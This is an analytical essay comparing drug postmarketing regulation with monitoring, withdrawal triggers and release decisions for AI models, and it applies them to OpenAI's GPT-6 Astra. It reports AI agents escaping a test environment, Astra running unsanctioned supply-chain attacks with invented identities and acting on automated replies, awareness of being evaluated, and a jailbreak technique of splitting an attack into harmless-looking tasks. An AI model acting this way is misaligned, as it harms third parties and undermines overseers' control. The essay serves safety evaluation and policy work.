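### Approval on condition of further study

The FDA can also order a company to keep studying its drug. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* found that 97 of the 110 new drugs approved from 2009 to 2012 came with at least one such requirement. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* (Skydel, Luxkaranayagam and colleagues, 2019) reports that only 31% of the requirements are for clinical trials, patient registries or studies that follow patients forward in time.

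Skydel and colleagues also looked at 37 drugs for which the FDA had not asked for new clinical studies. Companies ran 600 trials of these drugs anyway, but only 12% were confined to the use the FDA had first approved. About 60% tested the drug on other diseases. If no regulator asks for more tests of a model already on sale, an AI company may similarly spend its testing effort on its next model instead.

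A required study also needs a comparison group. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* examined 24 studies without one. Measured effectiveness never differed significantly from the earlier trials, but the studies could not show whether patients had more health problems than they would have had without the drug.

Later studies matter most for accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced in 1992. It lets the agency approve a drug for a serious condition based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint, provided the company later confirms a real benefit. If the company does not, the FDA can withdraw the approval. Skydel and colleagues note that confirmatory studies often lag by years. A company already selling the drug has little reason to hurry a study that could end its sales. Since the end of 2022, the FDA has been able to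 require the confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants approval.

*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) followed 52 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020. By April 2025, the FDA had converted the original approval to a regular one for 33 of them, 11 had lost it, and the other eight were still waiting after more than four years.

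### How often regulators act

Of the 52 cancer drugs, 36 had a safety action after approval, and the median time to the first was 2.2 years. An earlier study by Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 new drugs of all kinds approved from 2001 to 2010. About 31% had a safety action within ten years, and the median time to the first was 4.2 years, Fricker reported for the news site ecancer.

The two studies counted different things, so their results don't show that accelerated approval doubles the chance of a safety problem. Downing and colleagues counted withdrawals, safety announcements and new boxed warnings, the most serious kind on an American drug label. Mooghali and colleagues also counted ordinary new warnings, which 33 of their 52 drugs received. Under Downing and colleagues' definition, at most 12 of those 52 drugs had a safety action.

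Hagan, Ender and colleagues (2021), in *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies*, make a fairer comparison within one class of drug. After approval, 12 of the 19 antibodies with accelerated approval received a safety warning, compared with 22 of the 64 others. There was no such difference for boxed warnings, the most serious kind. Accelerated approval therefore seems to leave more side effects undiscovered, though most of them are not serious enough for a boxed warning.

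Most of the drugs with a safety action stayed on sale with better instructions, so a safety action doesn't mean that the approval was a false pass. Withdrawals for safety are a closer measure of false passes, and there were three among the 222 drugs in the earlier study and two among the 52 cancer drugs.

The FDA can restrict a drug's distribution to registered doctors, pharmacies and patients, a step between a warning and a withdrawal. It approved natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug, in November 2004. The makers suspended sales three months later, after some patients developed a rare and often fatal brain infection. RotaShield never returned to the market, but the FDA let natalizumab return in June 2006 under a programme that registers every patient and checks regularly for symptoms.

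These methods would be far too slow for AI. Anthropic released three versions of Fable within about five months, so a safety signal that took 2.2 years to emerge would usually concern a model that most people had stopped using.

### Watching a model in use

AI companies have rough equivalents for most of these methods.

| For drugs | For models |
|---|---|
| Spontaneous reports | User complaints, jailbreak bounties, incident disclosures |
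| Sentinel | Automated monitoring of requests and answers |
| Required studies | Red-teaming that continues after release |
| New warning on the label | Stricter classifier |
| Restricted distribution | Access for vetted users only |
| Withdrawal | Switching off one ability or the whole model |

A company that hosts its own model can record every prompt and response. Classifiers flag suspicious exchanges, and staff investigate the accounts and ban those they judge abusive. When the company learns of a new jailbreak, it can also search old records to see how many people had already used it. Drug companies have no comparable record of what every patient did. But the company can search only the records it still has. Under Anthropic's 30-day default retention period for Mythos, the company might find no trace of a jailbreak that someone used two months earlier.

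Companies also publish threat reports about the misuse they discover. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, and had broken into a few of them. The hackers had told the model that they worked for a security firm, and had divided the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and took about ten days to work out its extent, banning accounts as it found them. It had a record of the hackers' requests, but had to recognise them as parts of an attack before it could respond.

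Threat reports, like case reports in a medical journal, can show that a kind of misuse happens but not how common it is, partly because companies choose which cases to publish. Jailbreak bounties counter under-reporting better than drug-reaction reporting systems do, because they pay people for reports, while doctors usually get nothing for theirs. But a bounty won't attract someone who can earn more by using the jailbreak or selling it to criminals.

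A company can roughly estimate how much misuse it is missing by comparing what its monitoring finds with what outsiders report. Suppose monitoring finds 40 abusive accounts, outsiders report 20, and 10 accounts are on both lists. Monitoring found half of the reported accounts, so it may have found half of all abusive accounts. That would make 80 in total, of which the company knows about 50. The estimate is probably too low, because accounts that evade monitoring are likely to escape outsiders' notice too.

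#### What companies must report

California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's law will allow 72 hours when it takes effect in January 2027. Under the European code of practice, the deadline ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms, and is ten days for a death.

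California's law mostly covers incidents that have already hurt someone, though it also covers some cases where a model deceives its developer. A company that finds a universal jailbreak before anyone has done damage with it would generally not have to report it. Drug companies have to report suspected reactions before anyone has established the cause, so the regulator can notice patterns across several companies. AI regulators would benefit from a similar rule requiring AI companies to report serious jailbreaks confidentially.

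### What the logs cannot show

Driverless cars are much easier to monitor than language models. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless taxis. They had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The researchers could make this comparison because they knew how far the taxis had driven and how often human drivers crash.

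An AI company has no good measure of use comparable to miles driven. Accounts are a poor substitute because one person may have ten, and one business account may serve a million people through an app. It is also unknown how many frauds or cyberattacks the same people would have carried out without the model. Like Vioxx, a model could add substantially to a common harm without any single case looking unusual.

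Catastrophic harms are normally so rare that counting them is almost useless. Suppose a model triples the expected number of serious biological attacks from 0.1 to 0.3 a year. There is still about a 74% chance (e^−0.3) of a year without any attack, and the company could mistake such a year for evidence that its safeguards work.

A company's logs may also not show the harm, because someone who gets laboratory advice from a model in March might not use it until the following year, in another country. Patients who have a bad reaction to a drug usually want help, but an attacker hides the outcome and may spread the requests over several companies' models, so that no company sees the whole plan. For these harms, companies have to monitor earlier signs, such as suspicious requests and the time a red team needs to break the safeguards.

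### Writing the withdrawal triggers

If a company promises only to act when serious problems emerge, it will have to decide what counts as serious when every hour offline would lose it money. A useful trigger specifies a measured quantity, a level, a deadline and an owner (the person responsible for acting). The triggers below are invented examples that would suit the specimen release rule in the previous section.

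| Measured quantity | Level | Action and deadline | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed universal jailbreaks for a dangerous ability | 1 | Block the ability for the public within 4 hours | Safeguards lead on duty |
| Task-specific jailbreaks in the latest 1,000 red-team hours | 11 | Limit the ability to vetted users within 7 days | Head of safeguards |
| Serious misbehaviour, as a multiple of the previous model's rate | 95% interval entirely above 1.3 | Return users to the previous model within 3 days | Head of safety |
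| Share of traffic that monitoring covers | Below 99% for 6 hours | Block dangerous abilities in unmonitored traffic within 1 hour | Safeguards lead on duty |
| Further tests promised at release | Any unfinished after 90 days | End public access to the ability on day 91 | Board's safety committee |

The monitoring trigger exists because a broken monitor produces no alerts, which can look like an absence of misuse. The last trigger deals with late confirmatory trials. If public access ends automatically, the company has a strong reason to finish the tests on time.

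The owner must be able to act without calling a meeting, but restoring access should require the board committee's consent. Confirming a jailbreak also needs a deadline, because a company could otherwise avoid the first trigger by investigating indefinitely. If testers cannot confirm or refute a credible report within 24 hours, the owner should treat it as confirmed, although this means some false reports will cause short interruptions. The company should set the trigger levels low enough that it can act before risk reaches its limit, as in the safety case described earlier.

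#### How much harm fits into the gap

The right deadlines depend on what attackers can do before the company responds. Suppose a new jailbreak works for both hacking and biology. Twenty hackers a day use it, each sending ten requests, and monitoring detects one in 2,000 of these requests. The first alert comes after ten days on average. Staff need two days to understand it and two more to repair the safeguards, so the jailbreak works for 14 days on average.

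If each of 20 hackers has a 1% chance per day of carrying out a break-in that costs the victims $2 million, the expected loss is 20 × 0.01 × $2 million, or $400,000 a day. Over 14 days it is $5.6 million.

The biological attacker in the earlier safety case needed 30 days of answers, so one 14-day gap is not enough. But the attacker can keep the answers and wait for another jailbreak. If one appears every 60 days and the attacker learns of each immediately, the attacker gets the last two days of answers in the third gap and finishes the work on day 122.

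| Days each jailbreak works | Expected loss from hacking, per jailbreak | Day on which the biological attacker has all the answers |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | $5.6 million | 122 |
| 5 | $2 million | 305 |
| 3 | $1.2 million | 543 |
| 1 | $0.4 million | 1,741 |

Most of the 14 days pass before the first alert, so better detection helps more than a faster repair. If monitoring detected one request in 200, the first alert would come after about a day and the gap would shrink to five days. The hackers are easy to detect because they send many requests. A lone biological attacker needs only 90 answers, so they would have about a 4% chance of ever triggering an alert with the weaker monitoring and a 36% chance with the stronger monitoring.

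The company must also decide whether to switch the ability off during the two-day repair. If honest users gain $300,000 a day from it, switching it off is slightly better than accepting a loss of $400,000 a day. If someone posts the method online as the repair begins and the number of hackers rises to 500 a day, the expected loss becomes $10 million a day. The two days of repair would then cost about four times as much as the 12 days before them. The company should therefore respond to a published jailbreak within hours, even if the permanent repair takes longer.

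### Waymo and the freeways

A company can sometimes withdraw only part of a product. In 2026 Waymo twice took its driverless cars off freeways but kept them running on city streets. The dates up to June come from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. Those for November come from Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

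| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into freeway lanes under construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 16 June | Waymo starts updating the software |
| 25 June | Waymo starts to resume freeway driving |
| 29 June | All driverless cars have the update |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a closed section of Route 101 |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass police who are holding back traffic |
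| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |

In May, Waymo stopped the dangerous use within a day, which gave its engineers four weeks to prepare a repair without exposing more people to the fault, but the repair was not good enough. In November, California issued an order before Waymo had stopped freeway driving on its own. Waymo then paused freeway rides in every city that had them, although the order applied only to California.

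*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company still gives more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By Waymo's count, its cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. That is a good reason to keep the taxis running, but an average over all driving can hide a problem in one setting. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, adds that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, which means that many of those miles were driven by older versions.

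California wants Waymo to show that its cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before they return to freeways. Potter mentions no timetable. A numerical standard would make the condition clearer. By the rule of three, for example, driving through 300 varied construction zones without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate in similar zones is below 1%.

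An AI company can copy this approach by building separate switches before release. It might turn off a model's ability to act on websites while leaving ordinary conversation available, or block biology questions without affecting programming. Anthropic had no switch that could exclude only foreign nationals from Fable 5, so the government's order in June cut off everyone. A company that can only switch off everything will also hesitate longer before doing so. OpenAI had an easier choice with its sycophantic GPT-4o update, because it could return users to the previous version.

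### Weights that anyone can download

Waymo could update all 3,871 affected cars itself because it owned them. A company that publishes a model's weights gives up this kind of control, because people can copy the files, run them without an internet connection and build new models from them. Unlike the pills that remain after a drug is withdrawn, these copies don't eventually run out or expire. The company can remove its own download page but not the copies, and changing the licence will not deter a criminal.

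Publishing the weights also makes most of the monitoring and repair methods above ineffective, because people can run the model on their own machines and undo the refusal training with a modest amount of further training. Stolen weights create the same problems.

The break-even rule shows how much stricter the threshold should be for a model with public weights. Suppose an unsafe hosted model would do harm for three months before the company withdrew it, and that this harm would be 99 times the benefit lost through a false block. The company can then accept a 1% probability that the model is unsafe. If the weights are public and the harm continues at the same rate for three years until society's defences catch up, the total harm is 12 times as large and the limit falls to about 0.08%. Open weights may also bring more benefit, since researchers can study them and users don't depend on one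 company. But doubling the benefit raises the limit only to about 0.17%, roughly a sixth of the limit for the hosted model.

This calculation leaves out safeguards, which would widen the difference. The company should therefore test open weights as though they had no safeguards, after trying to make the model as dangerous as a capable attacker could. OpenAI did this before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that this version did not reach the High threshold.

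Attackers will also have years to find better ways of using the model, so the safety margin should be wider. In the earlier example with 400 dangerous tasks, the pass mark falls from 152 tasks to 76 if later users are expected to multiply the odds of success by five instead of two.

If equally capable weights are already public, the company may be able to justify a looser standard, but it should first check that its own model is no easier to adapt for harm.

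A company that wants to publish a model's weights can host the model for several months first. During that time, monitoring may reveal dangers that the tests missed, and the company can still switch the model off. But hosted use shows little about what people could do after retraining the model, so a trial period in which no problems appear cannot replace the tests on a deliberately modified version.

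## The procedure applied to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public 27 days after the first warning. It was the first model the company rated Critical in cybersecurity, which roughly means that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI published much of its evidence, so outsiders can see which steps were based on measurements and which on judgement.

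### The warning and the pause

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Astra was not involved. But on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had Critical ability.

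OpenAI acted on a finding of "cannot rule out", as Anthropic did with Opus 4. It stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all the model's work as an agent. A White House official said the company had voluntarily told the administration it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported on 10 August that OpenAI said it would eventually release the model. OpenAI had not settled the rating when it said this.

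On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results) on its latest models intended for release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company's largest planned training run and many other Astra and cybersecurity workloads were still on hold. Fortune's *openai says it paused ai training for two weeks* (2026) described this as OpenAI's first pause over safety and linked it to the company's promise to halt development at Critical. However, OpenAI later said the two weeks began with the Hugging Face incident, so the pause was at least partly a response to an accident.

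OpenAI never had to apply that promise in full. While the rating was provisional, it continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. It restarted the large run on 28 August, then on 1 September confirmed the Critical rating and declared the safeguards sufficient in the same announcement. If a company can keep a rating provisional until its safeguards are ready, it can decide when its promise takes effect. In OpenAI's favour, it applied its strictest security controls to Astra before it confirmed the rating.

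One of the new controls has both a deadline and a default action, which a good withdrawal trigger needs. When monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

### The evidence for a Critical rating

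OpenAI published most of the evidence in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on the day it released the model. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The test measures how far the model gets in turning each flaw into a working attack, counting everything it achieves in five attempts. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested.

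OpenAI suspected that memory had inflated this score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, recalled a different one published in 2024, and broke in with that. OpenAI therefore built a new set of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra ran its own code in 31.5% of cases, compared with 5.5% for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model released later that month. Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

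The drop from 100% to 31.5% probably exaggerates the effect of memory. The second figure looks like an average over single attempts, since 31.5% of 20 flaws is 6.3, which is not a whole number. The first figure counts a flaw as exploited if any of five attempts succeeded. A model with a 31.5% chance of exploiting each flaw on a single attempt would exploit about 85% of them at least once in five attempts. The sample is also small, and six successes out of 20 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 54%.

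In longer tests, OpenAI's own security experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools, and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a browser, but the experts found that the build it attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also took control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

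Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by an outside security laboratory, gives a more mixed picture. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, against 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. (Seven failures are weak evidence of inability, because a model with a 35% chance on each would fail all seven about 5% of the time.)

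OpenAI's definition of Critical requires success against "many" hardened systems or a novel attack carried out from start to finish. The card describes in detail two successes against hardened targets and gives no score at which a model becomes Critical. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, though it could have used Irregular's result to argue for the lower High rating and avoided some of the delay.

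The biology rating relied more on numbers. Astra scored 63% on questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, below the 80% threshold for concern. But OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, which raised the score to 90%. This is sensible because refusal training could otherwise hide an ability. Astra passed the thresholds on three of the four tests for High and on none of the four for Critical. It came closest to a Critical threshold on a test of predicting how well modified viruses assemble, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI calls the Critical thresholds preliminary and used a survey of 14 outside experts to help set most of them.

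### Whether the safeguards would hold

OpenAI tested Astra's refusals without the classifiers that protect the public version, using a fixed set of attacks written mostly by other models. Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity attacks (95% interval 88.4% to 94.4%), and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0% (53.9% to 64.1%). Judging by the intervals, the test had roughly 350 to 400 prompts. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but the choice of prompts may explain some of it, because OpenAI had told the attacking models to defeat earlier GPT models.

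Half of the prompts came from a held-out attacker, one that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. This guards against training on the test, but the 91.5% refusal rate averages the two halves. If Astra refused every attack from the familiar attackers, it refused only 83% of those from the held-out one.

A second test used attackers that hold a conversation and adjust to the model's answers. OpenAI also kept these attackers out of training, and it scored the model on its worst result in *n* attempts, so the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This is a much better measure of what a persistent attacker faces, and OpenAI reports that Astra improved on earlier models. Gray Swan, an outside testing company, used similar scoring for attacks that hide instructions in web pages and files. Within 15 attempts, these attacks succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios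 with Astra and 27.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI also attacked the complete system. Old jailbreaks no longer produced working exploits on ExploitBench, but automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the system to help with exploits. OpenAI added defences against these and was still testing those defences at release. Four outside red-teaming companies could see which layer had blocked each attempt, but none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

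The card does not estimate how long a skilled attacker would need to break the safeguards. It reports that part of the automated search used about 200,000 GPU-hours, but readers cannot convert this measure of OpenAI's effort into the effort an attacker would need.

### How much the zeros prove

OpenAI tested Astra's conduct with a honeypot, a tempting target that a well-behaved model should leave alone. It took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test that led to the Hugging Face incident, and planted a second copy of the item the model had to obtain in nearby infrastructure that was off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the off-limits target in 55.4% of runs (OpenAI's announcement two days earlier gave 56%), and Astra attacked it in none.

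The card omits the number of runs, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the exact zero-event bound. But it reports that Astra solved the assigned task legitimately in 1.3% of runs, which implies at least 75 runs, because no whole number of successes in fewer runs rounds to 1.3%. The 95% upper bound is therefore at most 4%. It may be much lower if there were many more runs, though repeated runs of the same few tasks provide less evidence than independent ones.

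The card gives run counts for several other tests in which OpenAI or its partners saw no failures.

| What never happened | Tests | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the honeypot | At least 75 | At most 4% |
| Action judged part of a wider misaligned plan, in replayed staff work | 54,218 | 0.006% |
| False data labels, when the prompt explained the harm they would do | 20,000 | 0.015% |
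| Successful email attack on dots, OpenAI's always-on agents | 2,638 | 0.11% |

The last row, which OpenAI added after the release, comes from only 100 chains of related attacks. If each chain counts as a single test, the bound rises to 3%. Apollo Research, the safety organisation behind the test of data labels, warned against drawing strong conclusions from low rates of misbehaviour. It had three days for testing. Statements that Astra might be under evaluation appeared in 41% of samples at one of the two reasoning settings Apollo reported and in 51% at the other.

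The replayed staff work gives a more useful comparison, with 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. The ratio is 0.47, with an interval from about 0.31 to 0.70, so Astra would easily pass the invented rule's margin of 1.3. In a separate test, Astra still tried to get around warnings in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol.

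AISI found contrary evidence when it simulated difficult cybersecurity tests in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 samples (12%), Astra attacked outside targets, for instance by inventing identities to slip malicious code into open-source projects. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500 samples. Astra often asked for permission first, but sometimes went ahead after only automated replies.

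These results are compatible with a honeypot test that recorded no events, because the bound calculated from that test applies only to further runs of the same test. They matter more for the release than the honeypot result does, since few users will think to forbid every target that an agent might choose. Astra also often considered that AISI's environment might be simulated. AISI did not know how much this affected Astra's behaviour and was still running experiments to find out when OpenAI released the model.

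### "Sufficiently" minimised

OpenAI's framework allows release if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The card divides that risk into attackers misusing Astra and the model itself acting without authorisation. OpenAI relies on refusals, classifiers, account bans and restricted access to counter attackers. It relies mainly on the model's training to prevent unauthorised action, with monitoring as a second layer. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and that monitoring may miss harmful actions or stop them too late.

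The card summarises a confidential report that informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leaders' decision. The public version contains no estimate of the remaining risk and no limit to compare it with.

| Step | Main evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Could not rule out Critical | Early tests and expert opinion | Judgement |
| Rated Critical in cybersecurity | Benchmarks, attacks on a browser and an operating system | Measurements, but no published pass mark |
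| Rated below Critical in biology | Four scores below four marks | Numbers, with preliminary marks |
| More resistant to jailbreaks than Sol | 91.5% against 59.0% refused | Numbers |
| Better behaved than Sol | No honeypot attacks against 55.4%; 34 flags against 73 | Numbers, with AISI's result against them |
| Risk sufficiently minimised | All of the above and the confidential report | Judgement |

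The numbers mostly show that Astra is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in particular ways. If the two models were equally capable, that would be nearly enough to show that Astra is no riskier overall. But Astra can do more damage when a safeguard fails, so it needs better safeguards just to keep the risk the same. OpenAI does not publish a calculation of how much better they need to be.

The invented decision rule would probably have delayed the release. Astra has the dangerous ability, so a public version would need to pass the jailbreak test. The card gives neither the number of new jailbreaks nor the red-team hours, and the test requires both. The rule also postpones a release when an expert tester has an unresolved concern, and AISI's finding would count as one.

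### The release and its critics

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with its strongest cybersecurity functions restricted. The company first gave advanced functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The ordinary version completed 2.4% of requests to prove that a flaw is exploitable by building a working attack, and the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%. Both figures come from ordinary requests, so they show how much the restriction withholds from honest users but are weak evidence of how well it resists an attacker.

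In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI argues that Astra resists jailbreaks better than its predecessor, respects restrictions more often, and works under monitoring that can stop it. OpenAI also argues that defenders need such models to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. Based on retrospective tests, it believes that even its older production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face incident.

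Critics doubt that better test results mean better behaviour. In *gpt 6 astra goes critical and openai keeps the key* (2026), a blogger suspects that the progress in alignment is also "progress in discretion". Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) notes that methods for understanding models may become less reliable as models grow more capable.

This objection has some force against the replayed staff work, because OpenAI identified misbehaviour there partly from the model's written reasoning, and a model that writes down less may be flagged less often. But the difference would disappear only if the monitor had missed just over half of Astra's serious cases and none of Sol's. The objection is weaker against the honeypot result, because an attack there would have been visible in the model's actions.

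Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* contrasts OpenAI's description of a well-behaved model with the scope violations that independent testers found. This is the strongest criticism because it rests on measured behaviour that OpenAI knew about before the launch. Axios was sceptical of the delay itself, observing that OpenAI and Anthropic talk of "pacing" their work but neither is stopping.

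The timetable left outsiders little chance to object. OpenAI announced on 1 September that the safeguards were sufficient and published the detailed evidence two days later, when the model was already on sale. Independent experts had tested Astra beforehand, but OpenAI needed no outside approval to release it.

### What came later

OpenAI revised the card several times in September. On 9 September it added that finding no failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings. It also said that it had not built training exercises to target the honeypot test, although its training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in general. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions after finding a misconfigured test, and reported updated versions of several behaviour tests. Astra again left the honeypot alone, while GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 59.6%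 of runs. None of these changes undermines the release decision.

On 28 September, the AI Security Institute published its own account of the simulated attacks, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). The institute reported that Astra took unsanctioned actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol when the classifiers meant to block such actions were turned off. The honeypot result was the opposite, so whether Astra is "better aligned than Sol" depends on the test. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) gives a higher rate than either figure in OpenAI's card.

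#### The December result

On 1 December AISI reported the Astra models' results on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it designed to be hard to break into, with no deliberately planted way in. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts spent five months building the network and expected it to withstand attacks for some time. GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 of its completed runs and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra on all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. With 11 successes out of 11, the 95% lower bound on GPT-6 Astra's success rate on that network is about 76%.

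The AI Security Institute had disabled the models' cybersecurity safeguards, so its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect performance in public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

Zero Energy greatly weakens the best argument for rating Astra below Critical, which was that Irregular had seen no success against fully hardened targets. It does not show that the release was a mistake, because OpenAI had already assumed that Astra was this capable when it chose the safeguards.

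It does affect the release decision indirectly, by showing how much depends on those safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. If someone found a jailbreak that kept the model's full ability, they could run four such attacks in a row in one day, or many at once. The four-hour deadline in the invented withdrawal triggers would interrupt an attack that fast only if the company confirmed the jailbreak almost immediately. Under the break-even rule, the more harm a false pass would do, the lower the acceptable chance that the safeguards are inadequate.

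Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now. AISI could test the release decision by having a red team attack the same network through the public version of the model, with every safeguard on, and measuring how long the team takes to get in.
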